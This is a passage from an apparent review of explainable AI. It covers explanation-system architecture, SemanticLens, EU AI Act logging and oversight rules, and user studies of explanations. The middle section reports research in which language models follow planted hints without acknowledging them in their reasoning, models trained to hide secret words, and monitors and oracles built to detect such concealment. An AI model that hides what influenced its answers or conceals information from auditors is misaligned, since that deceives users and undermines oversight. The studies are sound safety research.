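- *Scalability*: the system can serve one developer or many users with different needs.
- *Traceability*: someone can reconstruct which model, data and settings produced an explanation.
- *Adaptability*: developers can add or change explanation methods without interrupting the service.
- *Responsiveness*: answers arrive quickly enough, within about a second, that users don't lose their train of thought.

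These qualities can conflict. A thorough explanation may take far longer than a second to compute, so a designer may have to compute it in advance or use an approximation.

The most practical part of the blueprint is a table that matches what a user does on the screen ("interaction demand") with what the software must provide ("interaction supply"). In simplified form, it looks like this:

| The user wants to | The software must supply |
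|---|---|
| See more or less detail | Data that it can divide and combine consistently, with a record of where each view came from |
| Compare cases or models | Saved versions, identifiers that don't change and views that stay in step |
| Ask "what if?" | Fast recalculation or an approximation, and checks that the changed input is allowed |
| Switch between kinds of data, such as images and text | A consistent link between the different forms |
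| Return to earlier work | A log of actions, saved sessions and control over who can see them |

In the loan example, adding a slider for the size of the loan requires more than a small change to the screen. The task model has to produce a new prediction for every position of the slider, and the explanation module has to recompute the contributions.

### A search request in SemanticLens

Labarta and colleagues built one system to the blueprint, SemanticLens, which lets people examine neural networks that work with images. It is based on a method that Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, had published a year earlier. The method gives each component of a network, such as a single artificial neuron, a position in a space of meanings:

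1. Find the images that activate the component most strongly, and crop them to the parts that matter.
2. Pass the cropped images to a second model, such as CLIP, which converts both pictures and text into lists of numbers. A picture of a dog and the word "dog" get similar lists.
3. Average the lists. In tests on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, 30 images per component were enough for a stable average.

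A user can then search the network by typing a word. The second model converts the word into a list of numbers, and the program compares it with the average for each component:

similarity = (x · y) / (length of x × length of y)

The dot means multiplying the lists number by number and adding the results. For example, if the query were (3, 4) and a component were (4, 3), the similarity would be (12 + 12) / (5 × 5), or 0.96. A component at (4, −3) would score 0, meaning it is unrelated to the query. Dreyer and colleagues also subtract the component's similarity to an empty query, where one is available, to reduce background noise.

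Labarta and colleagues use a search for "pasta" in ResNet50, a network that recognizes objects in photographs. When the user selects ResNet50, the system loads the second model and the averages, which it has computed in advance. She types "pasta", and the interface sends a request to the search service. The service converts the word into numbers, fetches the averages, calculates the similarities and sends back a response. Both messages have a fixed format:

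| Message | Field | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Query | The search terms, here "pasta" |
| Request | Network | An identifier for the network she is examining |
| Request | Foundation model | The name of the second model, which converts text into numbers |
| Response | Query | The search term again |
| Response | Components | A ranked list, with an identifier and a similarity score for each component |
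| Response | Highest and lowest score | The range, which the interface uses to set the strength of the colors |

The interface then colors the matching components on a map. Component 858, labeled "carbonara", scores 1.00, and component 1268, labeled "dough", scores 0.74.

The score of exactly 1.00 suggests that the interface rescales the results so that the best match always gets the top value. If so, a search for something the network has never learned would also return a component with a score of 1.00. The response includes the original range, so the interface could warn the user when the best match is poor.

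The format is also less traceable than the blueprint requires. It has no field for the user, the time or the version of the network (unless the identifier includes the version). In SemanticLens, the agreed message formats fill the role of Orchestration and Governance, and the paper describes no audit log. To reconstruct a search later, someone would have to record the missing details elsewhere.

### Switching off a component

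A second screen lets users test how a component affects a particular prediction. Labarta and colleagues demonstrate it on WhyLesionCLIP, a model that classifies skin lesions. When they added the printed word "regular" to an image of a melanoma, the model no longer classified the image as melanoma.

SemanticLens ranks the network's components by how much they contributed to a prediction. Component 30496 had the highest contribution of those that responded to text in the image. The screen has a slider for each component, which changes its activation, the strength of its signal:

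a′ = a(1 + m)

Here a is the original activation, a′ is the new one and m is the position of the slider, from −1 to 1. If m is −1, the bracket becomes zero, so a′ is zero whatever a was, and the component sends nothing on to the rest of the network. If a component had an activation of 4, the slider would have these effects:

| m | Calculation | New activation |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 4 × 0 | 0 (off) |
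| −0.5 | 4 × 0.5 | 2 (halved) |
| 0 | 4 × 1 | 4 (unchanged) |
| 1 | 4 × 2 | 8 (doubled) |

The formula can't switch on a component that was silent, because any multiple of zero is still zero.

When the user set m to −1 for component 30496, the prediction returned to "melanoma". This is better evidence than the ranking alone because it shows that removing this one signal changed the diagnosis. She can now also expect trouble with any image that contains writing, just as someone who knows about the snow can expect trouble with huskies. She could even have found the component by searching the map for "text", before seeing any errors.

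But the demonstration covers one image, and the researchers already knew the right answer. A doctor with an undiagnosed patient would not know whether "melanoma" was the correction or the mistake, and she could keep moving sliders until the model's output matched her own opinion. The paper also doesn't report how switching off the component affects other images. Dreyer and colleagues note that a neuron can respond to several unrelated things, and that several neurons can perform the same function. Suppressing one may therefore remove something useful, or leave other neurons that still respond to text.

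### How independent the parts really are

Labarta and colleagues say that fixed message formats allow the interface and the services behind it to "evolve independently". In the same paper, they say that interface design and system architecture become "inseparable concerns" once explanations are interactive, because every new kind of interaction needs new backend capabilities.

Whether the module and interface can be changed separately depends on the change. A designer can replace the colored map with a list without changing the search service, because a list needs only the identifiers and scores already in the response. Engineers can also make the search faster without telling the designer. But the response contains nothing about errors, so if the designer wants to show how often the network is wrong on images that strongly activate a component, someone has to collect correct labels, compute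 the error rates, store them and add a field to the response. Information that would help users anticipate failures is likely to need this kind of change, as it did in the military simulators, where redesigning the question menu could not have explained the grenade.

A fixed format also doesn't guarantee that the contents keep their meaning. If engineers changed how they calculate a similarity score, the message would still be valid because the score would still be a number, but a screen that treats 0.7 as a strong match might mislead people. Replacing the second model would cause a larger problem, because the averages for all the components would have to come from the new model too.

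*Composable Building Blocks for Controllable and Transparent Interactive AI Systems* (Vanbrabant, Rovelo Ruiz and Vanacken, 2025) describes a heart disease predictor that combines three models and has two interfaces, one visual and one using a language model. Both interfaces get their information through the same set of software commands. A user could therefore ask a chatbot about a chart, and both would draw on the same data. The system is a preliminary prototype, and the paper reports no user study.

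X-SYS has had little more testing. Its only implementation, SemanticLens, comes from the same research group. Labarta and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that the blueprint works in other fields or helps designers. They also have not measured the four STAR qualities under realistic use or tested whether the system improves users' understanding. So far, they have shown only that a team can build software this way, as Core and colleagues had already shown for simulators.

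### What the EU AI Act requires

Traceability may soon be a legal matter as well as a design goal. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, and three of its articles concern the parts discussed here.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, and monitor it once it is in use. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. Those logs must include when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who checked the result. X-SYS calls for more than Article 12, which does not mention explanations. A log could therefore comply with the article's wording without showing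 what explanation a user saw.

Article 13 of the 2024 Act requires that deployers, the organizations that use a system, be able to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must describe the system's accuracy and limitations and, where applicable, its ability to supply information that helps explain its output. Of the three articles, this one comes closest to requiring an explanation module, but it does not prescribe a particular method.

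Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools". They must be able to interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output. The clinicians who saw the biased X-ray maps could override every prediction, but their accuracy still fell, so a provider would need more than an override button to make oversight effective.

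None of these three articles applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force on July 27, 2026, postponed them. The new date depends on the type of system:

| Type of high-risk system | Articles 12 to 14 apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems for uses listed in the Act, such as credit assessment, employment and education | December 2, 2027 |
| Systems that are part of products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

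The National Law Review gives these examples of the two types. The software that advises the loan officer would therefore normally fall under the earlier date, and a melanoma classifier sold as a high-risk medical device under the later one. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

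## Language models that explain themselves

A loan officer can also give an application to an ordinary chatbot and ask what to do. One language model then writes the recommendation, the reasons for it and the replies to her questions, so the task model, the explanation module and most of the explanation interface are the same program. This is easy to set up because nobody has to connect separate parts. But the reasons don't come from a SHAP calculation, and a language model can write a convincing explanation even when it doesn't match what the model computed.

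The model writes its text in small pieces called tokens. Each token depends on the text before it, so it matters when the explanation appears. If the officer asks "Why?" after reading the recommendation, the reply can't have influenced the recommendation. It is a post hoc explanation and may just list the reasons people usually give for refusing a loan, much as a reconstructive explainer would.

Many newer models write *reasoning text*, also called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. The answer can depend on this text because the model takes it as input, but it doesn't have to. A model may need to write down intermediate results to multiply 4,657 by 3,286, but probably not to answer whether a hamster can drive a bus. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) call the first case "CoT-as-computation" and the second "CoT-as-rationalization".

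Researchers can test which role the text plays by cutting it short or inserting a mistake. If the answer stays the same, it probably didn't depend on the part that was cut or changed. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes early tests of this kind, in which the reasoning of larger and more capable models seemed less faithful.

### Predicting the answer to a changed question

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats faithfulness, plausibility and utility as separate qualities. An explanation has utility if it helps people achieve what they want. An explanation that doesn't match the model's computation might still help someone predict what the model will do next.

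*Counterfactual simulatability* measures this. A person sees a question and the model's answer, then predicts the model's answer to a changed version of the question. The gain from an explanation is:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy with the answer alone

In an example from Hong and Roth's *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), GPT-4 answered "no" when asked whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. The changed question is whether they could if someone modified them to match the size, shape and weight of standard pins.

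GPT-4's explanation cites the different shapes and weights, which suggests that the new answer will be "yes". But it also mentions that Oscars are awards for acting and that the game would probably damage them, and both points still apply to modified Oscars. The explanation doesn't rank these reasons, so a careful reader could predict either answer.

Hong and Roth took their yes/no questions from StrategyQA, whose questions require several background facts. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 answered them and wrote both kinds of explanation, one before the answer and one after. Each question had seven changed versions. The three models wrote one each, and the other four came from specific edits: changing an assumption (as with the Oscars), swapping a word for a related one, replacing a word such as "all" with "some", or adding a background fact.

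In a test of GPT-4's explanations using 50 of the original questions, 28 student volunteers made predictions first from the answer alone and then with the explanation. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

The gain in accuracy is about 14 more correct answers out of 700. Hong and Roth report no significance test for it, and chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The study also had no group that made a second round of predictions without explanations, so practice may account for some of the extra confidence. On questions with a changed assumption, participants were right only 36% of the time without the explanation and 40% with it, both below the 50% expected from guessing.

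Participants' comments suggest why the explanations helped so little. The explanations worked well when they stated a rule that also settled the new question. For instance, GPT-4 had explained that US schools provide free or cheaper lunches to eligible students, and a participant used this to predict correctly its answer about whether students were guaranteed lunch. In another case, GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A participant inferred that it would call police work dangerous and switched from a right prediction to a wrong one.

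Hong and Roth also used two language models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1, as judges in place of people. The gains look far larger with these judges than with people. The table covers changed questions written by GPT-4.

| Who predicted GPT-4's answer | Measure | Answer alone | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Questions attempted | 57% | 91% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Right, out of all questions | 48% | 81% |
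| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Right, out of those attempted | 84% | 88% |
| GPT-4.1 | Questions attempted | 77% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | Right, out of all questions | 66% | 81% |
| GPT-4.1 | Right, out of those attempted | 86% | 88% |
| People | Right, out of all questions | 46% | 47% |

(The judges' figures are for explanations written before the answer. The figures for people combine both kinds of explanation and cover fewer questions.)

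The judges could decline to make a prediction, which the researchers counted as a wrong answer, while people always had to choose. If GPT-3.5 Turbo had guessed at random whenever it declined, its score would have been about 69% without the explanation and 85% with it, which halves the gain from 33 points to 16. The explanations mostly made the judges decline less often. The judges also agreed with people's predictions only about 60% of the time, so they are poor substitutes for human participants.

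Explanations written before the answer gave the judges no clear advantage over those written afterward. This may not hold for newer models trained to reason at length, since none of the three tested was of that kind. The experiment also measured simulatability, not failure prediction.

### Planting a hint

Utility doesn't establish faithfulness, which researchers test separately by planting a hint in the question. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes the procedure:

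1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a particular wrong option.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to that option.
4. Check whether the reasoning text acknowledges the hint.

faithfulness rate = switches in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint / all switches

Suppose a model answers B to a chemistry question, then switches to C after a hint that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If its reasoning covers only the chemistry, it leaves out the hint that changed the answer.

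The same omission could mislead the loan officer. If she mentions that the applicant seems unreliable, the chatbot may recommend refusal partly because of her remark. If its reasoning cites only his income, she may take the recommendation as independent support for her hunch. MYCIN avoided this problem by listing the doctor's own suggestion of *E. coli* among the grounds for its conclusion.

Anthropic published results from this test in its 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, according to Young. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so length is not a sign of faithfulness. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's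 Nest* summarizes the paper as concluding that reading the reasoning can flag bad behavior but can't rule it out.

Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. It also depended on the hint:

| Hint | Acknowledged |
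|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% |
| The grading program expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorization | 79.4% |

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's figure. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed in the meantime, and the language model that judged the responses used a broader definition of acknowledgment. Classifying the same responses a second way, with keywords and a panel of three models, raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6% and the rate for Qwen3.5-27B from 68.3% to 98.9%. A faithfulness rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the hints were worded and how the responses were judged.

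In a rough keyword search, Young also found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers that users read. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. An interface that shows only the final answer can therefore hide information the model has already produced.

### When the reasoning has to appear in the text

In the most recent replication, published in October 2026, Dhoot and colleagues repeated a 2025 experiment by Scott Emmons and colleagues, who had adapted Anthropic's test. Emmons and colleagues argued that a model can follow a simple hint without mentioning it, but has to write out its working to follow a sufficiently complicated one.

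A simple hint was a wrong answer in a tag beside the question. A complex hint might be (X + D) mod 4, with the letters numbered from A = 0. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26. Dividing by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, which stands for option C.

Dhoot and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, each on 60 questions that it could usually answer correctly. They counted how often a model gave the answer a hint suggested without acknowledging the hint, then subtracted how often it gave that answer without the hint.

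With simple hints, this excess was positive for every model, ranging from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron3-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, it fell close to zero for most models and to 5 points for GPT-5.5. Qwen3.5-122B still had an excess of 17 points, although its complex hints were of a different type. Claude Opus 4.8 often followed complex hints, but its reasoning almost always disclosed them.

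This is encouraging for anyone who reads reasoning text to catch serious misconduct, if the misconduct requires several difficult steps. It is less reassuring for the loan officer, whose passing remark is a simple hint. Dhoot and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't distinguish a model that is unable to work out a hint from one that is less inclined to follow it after reasoning explicitly. They didn't instruct the models to hide their reasoning, and training that penalizes openness might make models less open.

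Training seems to affect how models handle hints. Dhoot and colleagues examined versions of the open model OLMo 3 from successive stages of its training. After training on example answers, its reasoning often described the conflict openly, as in "Given that the answer is B according to the metadata, I'll go with B". After further training toward preferred answers, the model followed hints less often, but when it did, it tended to construct an argument for the planted answer. The share of followed hints that it did not acknowledge rose from 43% to 57%. Users would probably find the later version's reasoning more convincing, although it was less faithful.

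OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's reasoning text is harder to monitor than its predecessor's and that developers need auditing methods beyond reading that text.

### Modules that put activations into words

As a language model processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token. Activations can contain information that never appears in the output. A second model can learn to answer questions about them in ordinary language, which makes the explanation module separate again from the model it explains.

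Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, describe such a module. It starts as a copy of the model it will examine, with a small set of additional weights that the researchers train. To use it, they run the original model on some text and save the activations. The oracle then receives a prompt with placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder, the program adds a saved activation, *v*, to the oracle's own activation, *h*:

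h′ = h + (length of h) × v / (length of v)

The formula keeps the direction of *v* but gives it the same length as *h*. If *h* were (3, 4) and *v* were (0, 10), their lengths would be 5 and 10, so the program would add (0, 5) to *h*, giving (3, 9). Real activations have thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

The training set contained about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about hidden instructions, for example what tone the assistant has orders to use;
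- yes/no questions about a text, for example whether a statement is true;
- requests to predict the words just before or after the saved activations.

The last kind needs no human labeling because the right answer is already in the text. Training also took fairly little compute, about 10 hours on one high-end processor for a model with 8 billion parameters.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models with known secrets. Some of these models played the word game Taboo, each giving hints about a secret word it had learned never to use. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that examined a model's internals. On models that followed secret encoded instructions, it scored 59%, compared with 52%. A simpler method, which needed no access to the activations, started a message with "The secret is" and let the model finish. The oracle matched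 or beat this method on two of the three types of secret.

These results are impressive because the oracle had never trained on activations from models with secrets. They also call for caution, because its answers about Taboo words were still wrong almost four times out of five. The researchers could recognize the wrong answers because they knew the secrets, but someone examining an unfamiliar model would not know them.

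The wording of a question can also affect the answer. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), researchers asked an oracle whether a model treated its situation as a test or as real use. They presented the two options in both orders to offset any tendency to favor the option that came last.

Specialized training doesn't always make an oracle more reliable. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that an oracle trained further on activations from secret-word models can develop blind spots for particular concepts. An auditor who asks about such a concept might get a fluent answer that misses it.

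The same paper describes a related design, Anthropic's Natural Language Autoencoders of 2026. A verbalizer turns an activation into a description, and a reconstructor turns the description back into an activation. Comparing the reconstruction with the original activation checks the description without requiring a known secret. If the two are close, the description must have preserved much of the information. The description could still mislead human readers if the reconstructor relied on details of the wording that mean nothing to them.

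Karvonen and colleagues' main evaluations compare an oracle's answers with facts the researchers already know. They don't test whether people who question an oracle get better at predicting a model's behavior or rejecting its errors. The loan chatbots gave people accurate information about the model and still increased overreliance, so showing that an oracle is accurate would not show that it helps people in these ways.

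### Whether to separate the explainer again

The strongest reason for a separate explainer is that a model may not reveal what its user most needs to know. The Taboo models were trained not to reveal their secret words, so asking them directly was likely to fail. Developers can also test an explainer on models whose secrets they already know, and improve it without changing the task model.

However, an Activation Oracle is not fully independent of the model it examines. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that the two share all their weights except the small sets added in training, so they could also share some weaknesses. The oracle is also as opaque as the model it explains, and its sentences are under no constraint like the one on SHAP's contributions, which must add up to the prediction.

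In *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, Li (2026) objects to separate explainers because they may misrepresent the model and contribute nothing to its predictions. Li's alternative, RashomonLLM, divides the work among three language-model agents. One writes explanations of the patterns in a data set, another uses them to make predictions, and a third revises the instructions to align the two. Li reports that this improved accuracy in predicting which customers would leave, how long patients would survive and what live-stream viewers would click on.

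These results support using explanations to make predictions, but they don't show that the explanations match the model's computation. Li instead defines faithfulness as closeness to the true relationships in the data. For example, the claim that applicants with many recent credit inquiries default more often could be true of borrowers even if the model ignored inquiries when it refused this applicant. The agent that makes the predictions is a language model, so a planted hint could influence it without appearing in the explanation.

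A language model can also write a program for ordinary software to run. Young cites one such method, Faithful CoT. The program accurately shows how the software reached the answer, but the language model may have translated the question wrongly, as in the planning chatbot. The method also works only for questions that a formal language can express, which probably excludes "Does this applicant's explanation for the missed payments sound credible?"

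Reasoning text is more useful than any separate explainer when the model needs the text to reach its answer, because the text is then part of the computation. A separate explainer is more useful when an influence is simple enough to affect the answer without appearing in the text. The loan officer could ask an oracle whether her remark about the applicant had affected the recommendation, then compare its reply with the chatbot's stated reasons. If the two conflicted, she would have reason to review the application, but she still wouldn't know which was wrong.

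## Measuring what the module and the interface each contribute

Researchers have usually changed what an explanation contains, how people see it, or both at once. The table shows what they did in the main cases so far.

| Case | Module | Interface | What researchers varied | What they measured | Failure prediction tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert systems | The rules that ran, later with the reasons behind them | Typed questions, answers in English | Nothing under controlled conditions | Whether the programs gave the intended answers | No |
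| EluciDebug | The classifier's own word ratios | Panels that also accepted corrections | Explanations and word corrections together | Classifier accuracy; a quiz on its reasons | No |
| DARPA program | Different for each team | Different for each team | Planned: full, partial or no explanations | Planned: satisfaction, understanding, performance, reliance | Planned, but the program's summary gives no rates |
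| Tank game | Reward bars, saliency maps | Displays beside the game | Which explanations people saw | Predicted moves; descriptions of the agent | No |
| Tug of War | Search tree | Tree display | With or without a guided review | Known faults found | Partly: people knew the agent would lose |
| Apartment prices | The model's formula | Formula on the screen | Formula shown or hidden; two or eight features | Predictions of the model's output; price estimates | Yes, with two overpriced apartments |
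| Hospital diagnoses | Saliency maps | Maps laid over X-rays | Maps shown or hidden; standard or biased model | Diagnostic accuracy | Indirectly, with the biased model |
| Family planning | Conflicts and corrections | Chat or fixed questions | Interface only | Points scored | No |
| Credit limits | SHAP chart or curves | No chatbot or one of two chatbots | Both | Knowing what an explanation can't show | No |
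| Loan decisions | Five explanation methods | Dashboard or chatbots | Interface; explanations or none | Decisions when the model was right and wrong | Yes |
| SemanticLens | Scores for network components | Searchable map, sliders | Nothing | Demonstrations only | No |
| Language models | The model's own explanation | Text | Explanation shown or hidden | Predicted answers to changed questions | No |

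Only the credit limit study combined different explanation methods with different interfaces, and it did not test failure prediction.

### Crossing two modules with two interfaces

Suppose a team replaces both the module and the interface of its explainable system, and the share of the model's errors that users catch rises from 30% to 50%. The team knows the new system is better, but it doesn't know which change was responsible or whether both were needed.

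To measure what the module and the interface each contribute, a study of two modules and two interfaces has to test all four combinations. In an invented example, module A computes how much each feature contributed to a prediction. Module B computes this too, along with how often the model was wrong about similar cases. One interface is a chart with room only for the contributions, and the other is a dialog that lets users ask for anything the module has computed.

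| Errors caught (invented figures) | Chart | Dialog | Gain from the dialog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module A | 30% | 32% | 2 points |
| Module B | 31% | 50% | 19 points |
| Gain from module B | 1 point | 18 points | |

The average effect of each part is the mean of its two gains, and the interaction is the difference between the dialog's two gains:

- module: (1 + 18) / 2 = 9.5 points
- interface: (2 + 19) / 2 = 10.5 points
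- interaction: 19 − 2 = 17 points

The interaction is large because each new part is nearly useless without the other. Users who have module B and a chart never see the error rates. Users who have module A and a dialog can ask about error rates, but module A can't provide them.

A study comparing only the old system (A with a chart) and the new one (B with a dialog) would show a gain of 20 points, but not how the module and the interface each contributed to it. The gain would be the same if the dialog had raised the rate to 50% with either module, in which case the team could have kept module A. If the team instead changed only one part of the old system at a time, it would find gains of 1 and 2 points, expect about 3 from making both changes, and perhaps abandon a combination worth 20.

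The two averages add up to the full 20 points and match the shares that SHAP's rule would assign if the module and the interface were two features of a model. But the actual gain from replacing the module is either 1 or 18 points, depending on the interface, rather than the average of 9.5.

Detecting an interaction takes four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size. If each of the four groups has *n* people and individual scores have a standard deviation of *s*, the standard error (the typical size of a chance error) is *s*/√*n* for an average effect and 2*s*/√*n* for the interaction. The team would also need the matching figures for correct predictions.

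The credit limit study came closest to this design. The full Explanation Navigator, a chatbot that corrects misreadings and offers a better explanation, helped people recognize more of the unanswerable questions as unanswerable. The share they recognized rose by a similar amount with both explanations, 37 percentage points with the SHAP chart and 44 with the curves. The comparison is rough because the two explanations can answer different questions, and because the full Navigator could add a second explanation to the one on the screen, which changed some of the content as well as the interface.

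Researchers can study part of the module's contribution without any users. They could train a simple program to guess, from the explanations alone, whether each prediction is right. If the program does no better than chance, a new interface is unlikely to help. They could then repeat the test with only the content that reaches the screen, and any drop in accuracy would reflect information lost in the interface. Guided Zoom, the Berkeley technique that revised a network's answers, suggests that some explanations contain information about whether a prediction is right. The test is an imperfect guide to how well people would do, because the program may use patterns too subtle for them to see, and they may have other information about the case.

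### When the measures disagree

DARPA's plan listed satisfaction, understanding, performance and reliance separately. Recent experiments show how far apart such measures can be.

In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) used chess to test *placebic* explanations, which sound like reasons but carry no information. Online participants practiced on up to ten puzzles, each involving a fork (one piece attacks two others) or a pin (a piece can't move without exposing a more valuable one). After a wrong move, a chat box recommended the best move. One group saw only the recommendation. The second also saw a placebic explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous." The third also saw an "actionable" explanation, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." Everyone then tried up to five puzzles without help.

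The researchers scored each puzzle for both accuracy and speed:

score = 1 / √(number of moves × number of seconds)

Someone who solved a puzzle in 2 moves and 32 seconds would score 1/√64, or 0.125.

| Average score | No explanation | Placebic | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with recommendations | 0.119 | 0.130 | 0.126 |
| Test, without help | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 |

During practice, people given placebic explanations did significantly better than people given none. In the test, they did significantly worse than people given actionable explanations. The actionable group did better than the group without explanations, but not significantly.

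In the questionnaires, however, satisfaction did not differ significantly between the three groups, and people did not rate the actionable explanations as more informative than the placebic ones. A researcher could not have distinguished the useful explanations from the placebic ones using these ratings alone.

Shymanski and colleagues go too far in concluding that people are equally satisfied with any coherent explanation, because failing to find a difference among 96 people doesn't prove that there is none. The researchers had also predicted that even an empty explanation would please people more than none, but the group without explanations was about as satisfied as the others. The others may have been more annoyed, since the rest of the screen blurred whenever an explanation appeared. The test scores also need some caution, because the researchers discarded 163 of the 371 attempts for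 being unfinished, taking more than five minutes or containing more than ten mistakes.

Still, a placebic group is a useful way to separate the parts of a system. It keeps the interface and removes the content that a module would supply. In the chess test, adding a chat message with no content changed the score by −0.008, and putting real content into the message changed it by +0.027. (The researchers wrote the messages themselves, so these figures show what a good module might contribute, not what an existing one does.)

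Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, kept the content the same and changed the display. They first developed a six-item questionnaire about how predictable a system feels, with statements such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give." They gave 200 people 20 examples from a program that labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative by adding up a score for each word. Some people saw the importance of each word as a heatmap, some as a bar chart, and some saw only the labels. Some could also type in their own sentences. For two further groups, they added random noise to the word scores, which made the program less consistent. Afterward, everyone predicted the program's labels for new sentences.

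| Change | How predictable the program felt | How well people predicted it |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap instead of bar chart | More predictable | No significant difference |
| Random noise added | No significant difference | Worse |

People thus reacted to a change in the display that did not measurably help them, and did not notice noise that made their predictions worse. The heatmap also made the program feel more predictable but lowered their trust in it.

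The paper reports that the questionnaire score predicts how well people anticipate the program, but this holds only in a statistical model that also adjusts for trust and other factors. The simple correlation between the score and how well people anticipated the program was only 0.05, so the questionnaire can't replace a prediction test. With only 25 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from either display. Another possible reason for the lack of benefit is that both displays showed how much a word mattered but left out whether it counted as positive or negative, even though the program had computed this.

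Confidence can also rise without any gain in accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 students visual puzzles, each a grid with one picture missing. The students answered each puzzle first alone, then after seeing an AI's answer, and finally after seeing an explanation.

| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
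|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved accuracy but not confidence, and the explanation was followed by more confidence but no further gain in accuracy. (No group took a third look without an explanation, so the extra look may account for some of the confidence.)

Even with a single measure, the results can depend on how it is scored. In the Oregon State experiments, right-or-wrong scoring mostly failed to detect differences between two versions of an explanation, but Loss in Value showed them.

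### Right and wrong advice, counted separately

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars to judge whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable. The language model GPT-5.1 had judged each price once from photographs, once from the car's specifications, and once from both. All participants saw the judgment based on both, which was right for 75% of the cars. The researchers varied whether participants also saw the other two judgments and whether they saw written explanations.

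| What people saw | Accepted right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall judgment only | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| With separate judgments | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| With an explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| With both additions | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

When people saw the separate judgments, they accepted right advice significantly more often and rejected wrong advice significantly less often. Explanations also significantly increased acceptance of right advice, but the drop in rejection of wrong advice was not statistically significant. Neither addition made people better at telling right advice from wrong.

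Accuracy rose because the advice was usually right. Between the first and last rows, the acceptance of right advice rose by 9.6 points and the rejection of wrong advice fell by 8.4. With a model that is right 75% of the time, the effect on accuracy is:

0.75 × 9.6 − 0.25 × 8.4 = 5.1 points

The same changes in behavior would raise accuracy by only 0.6 points if the model were right half the time, and would lower it by 1.2 points if the model were right 40% of the time. An experimenter can therefore make the same explanation look helpful or harmful through the choice of model.

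Most of the effect of showing the separate judgments came from cars whose photographs and specifications led to the same verdict. When participants saw this agreement, they accepted right advice more often (80.0%, up from 70.8%) but rejected wrong advice less often (25.0%, down from 37.5%). Seeing a disagreement had almost no effect. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the judgments agreed, so agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right. All the judgments also came from the same model, which made their agreement much weaker evidence than a second opinion from someone else.

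Disagreement could still be useful as a warning, since it might well predict errors in a real system. The researchers had deliberately removed that connection from the study, and participants got no feedback that could have taught them what a disagreement meant.

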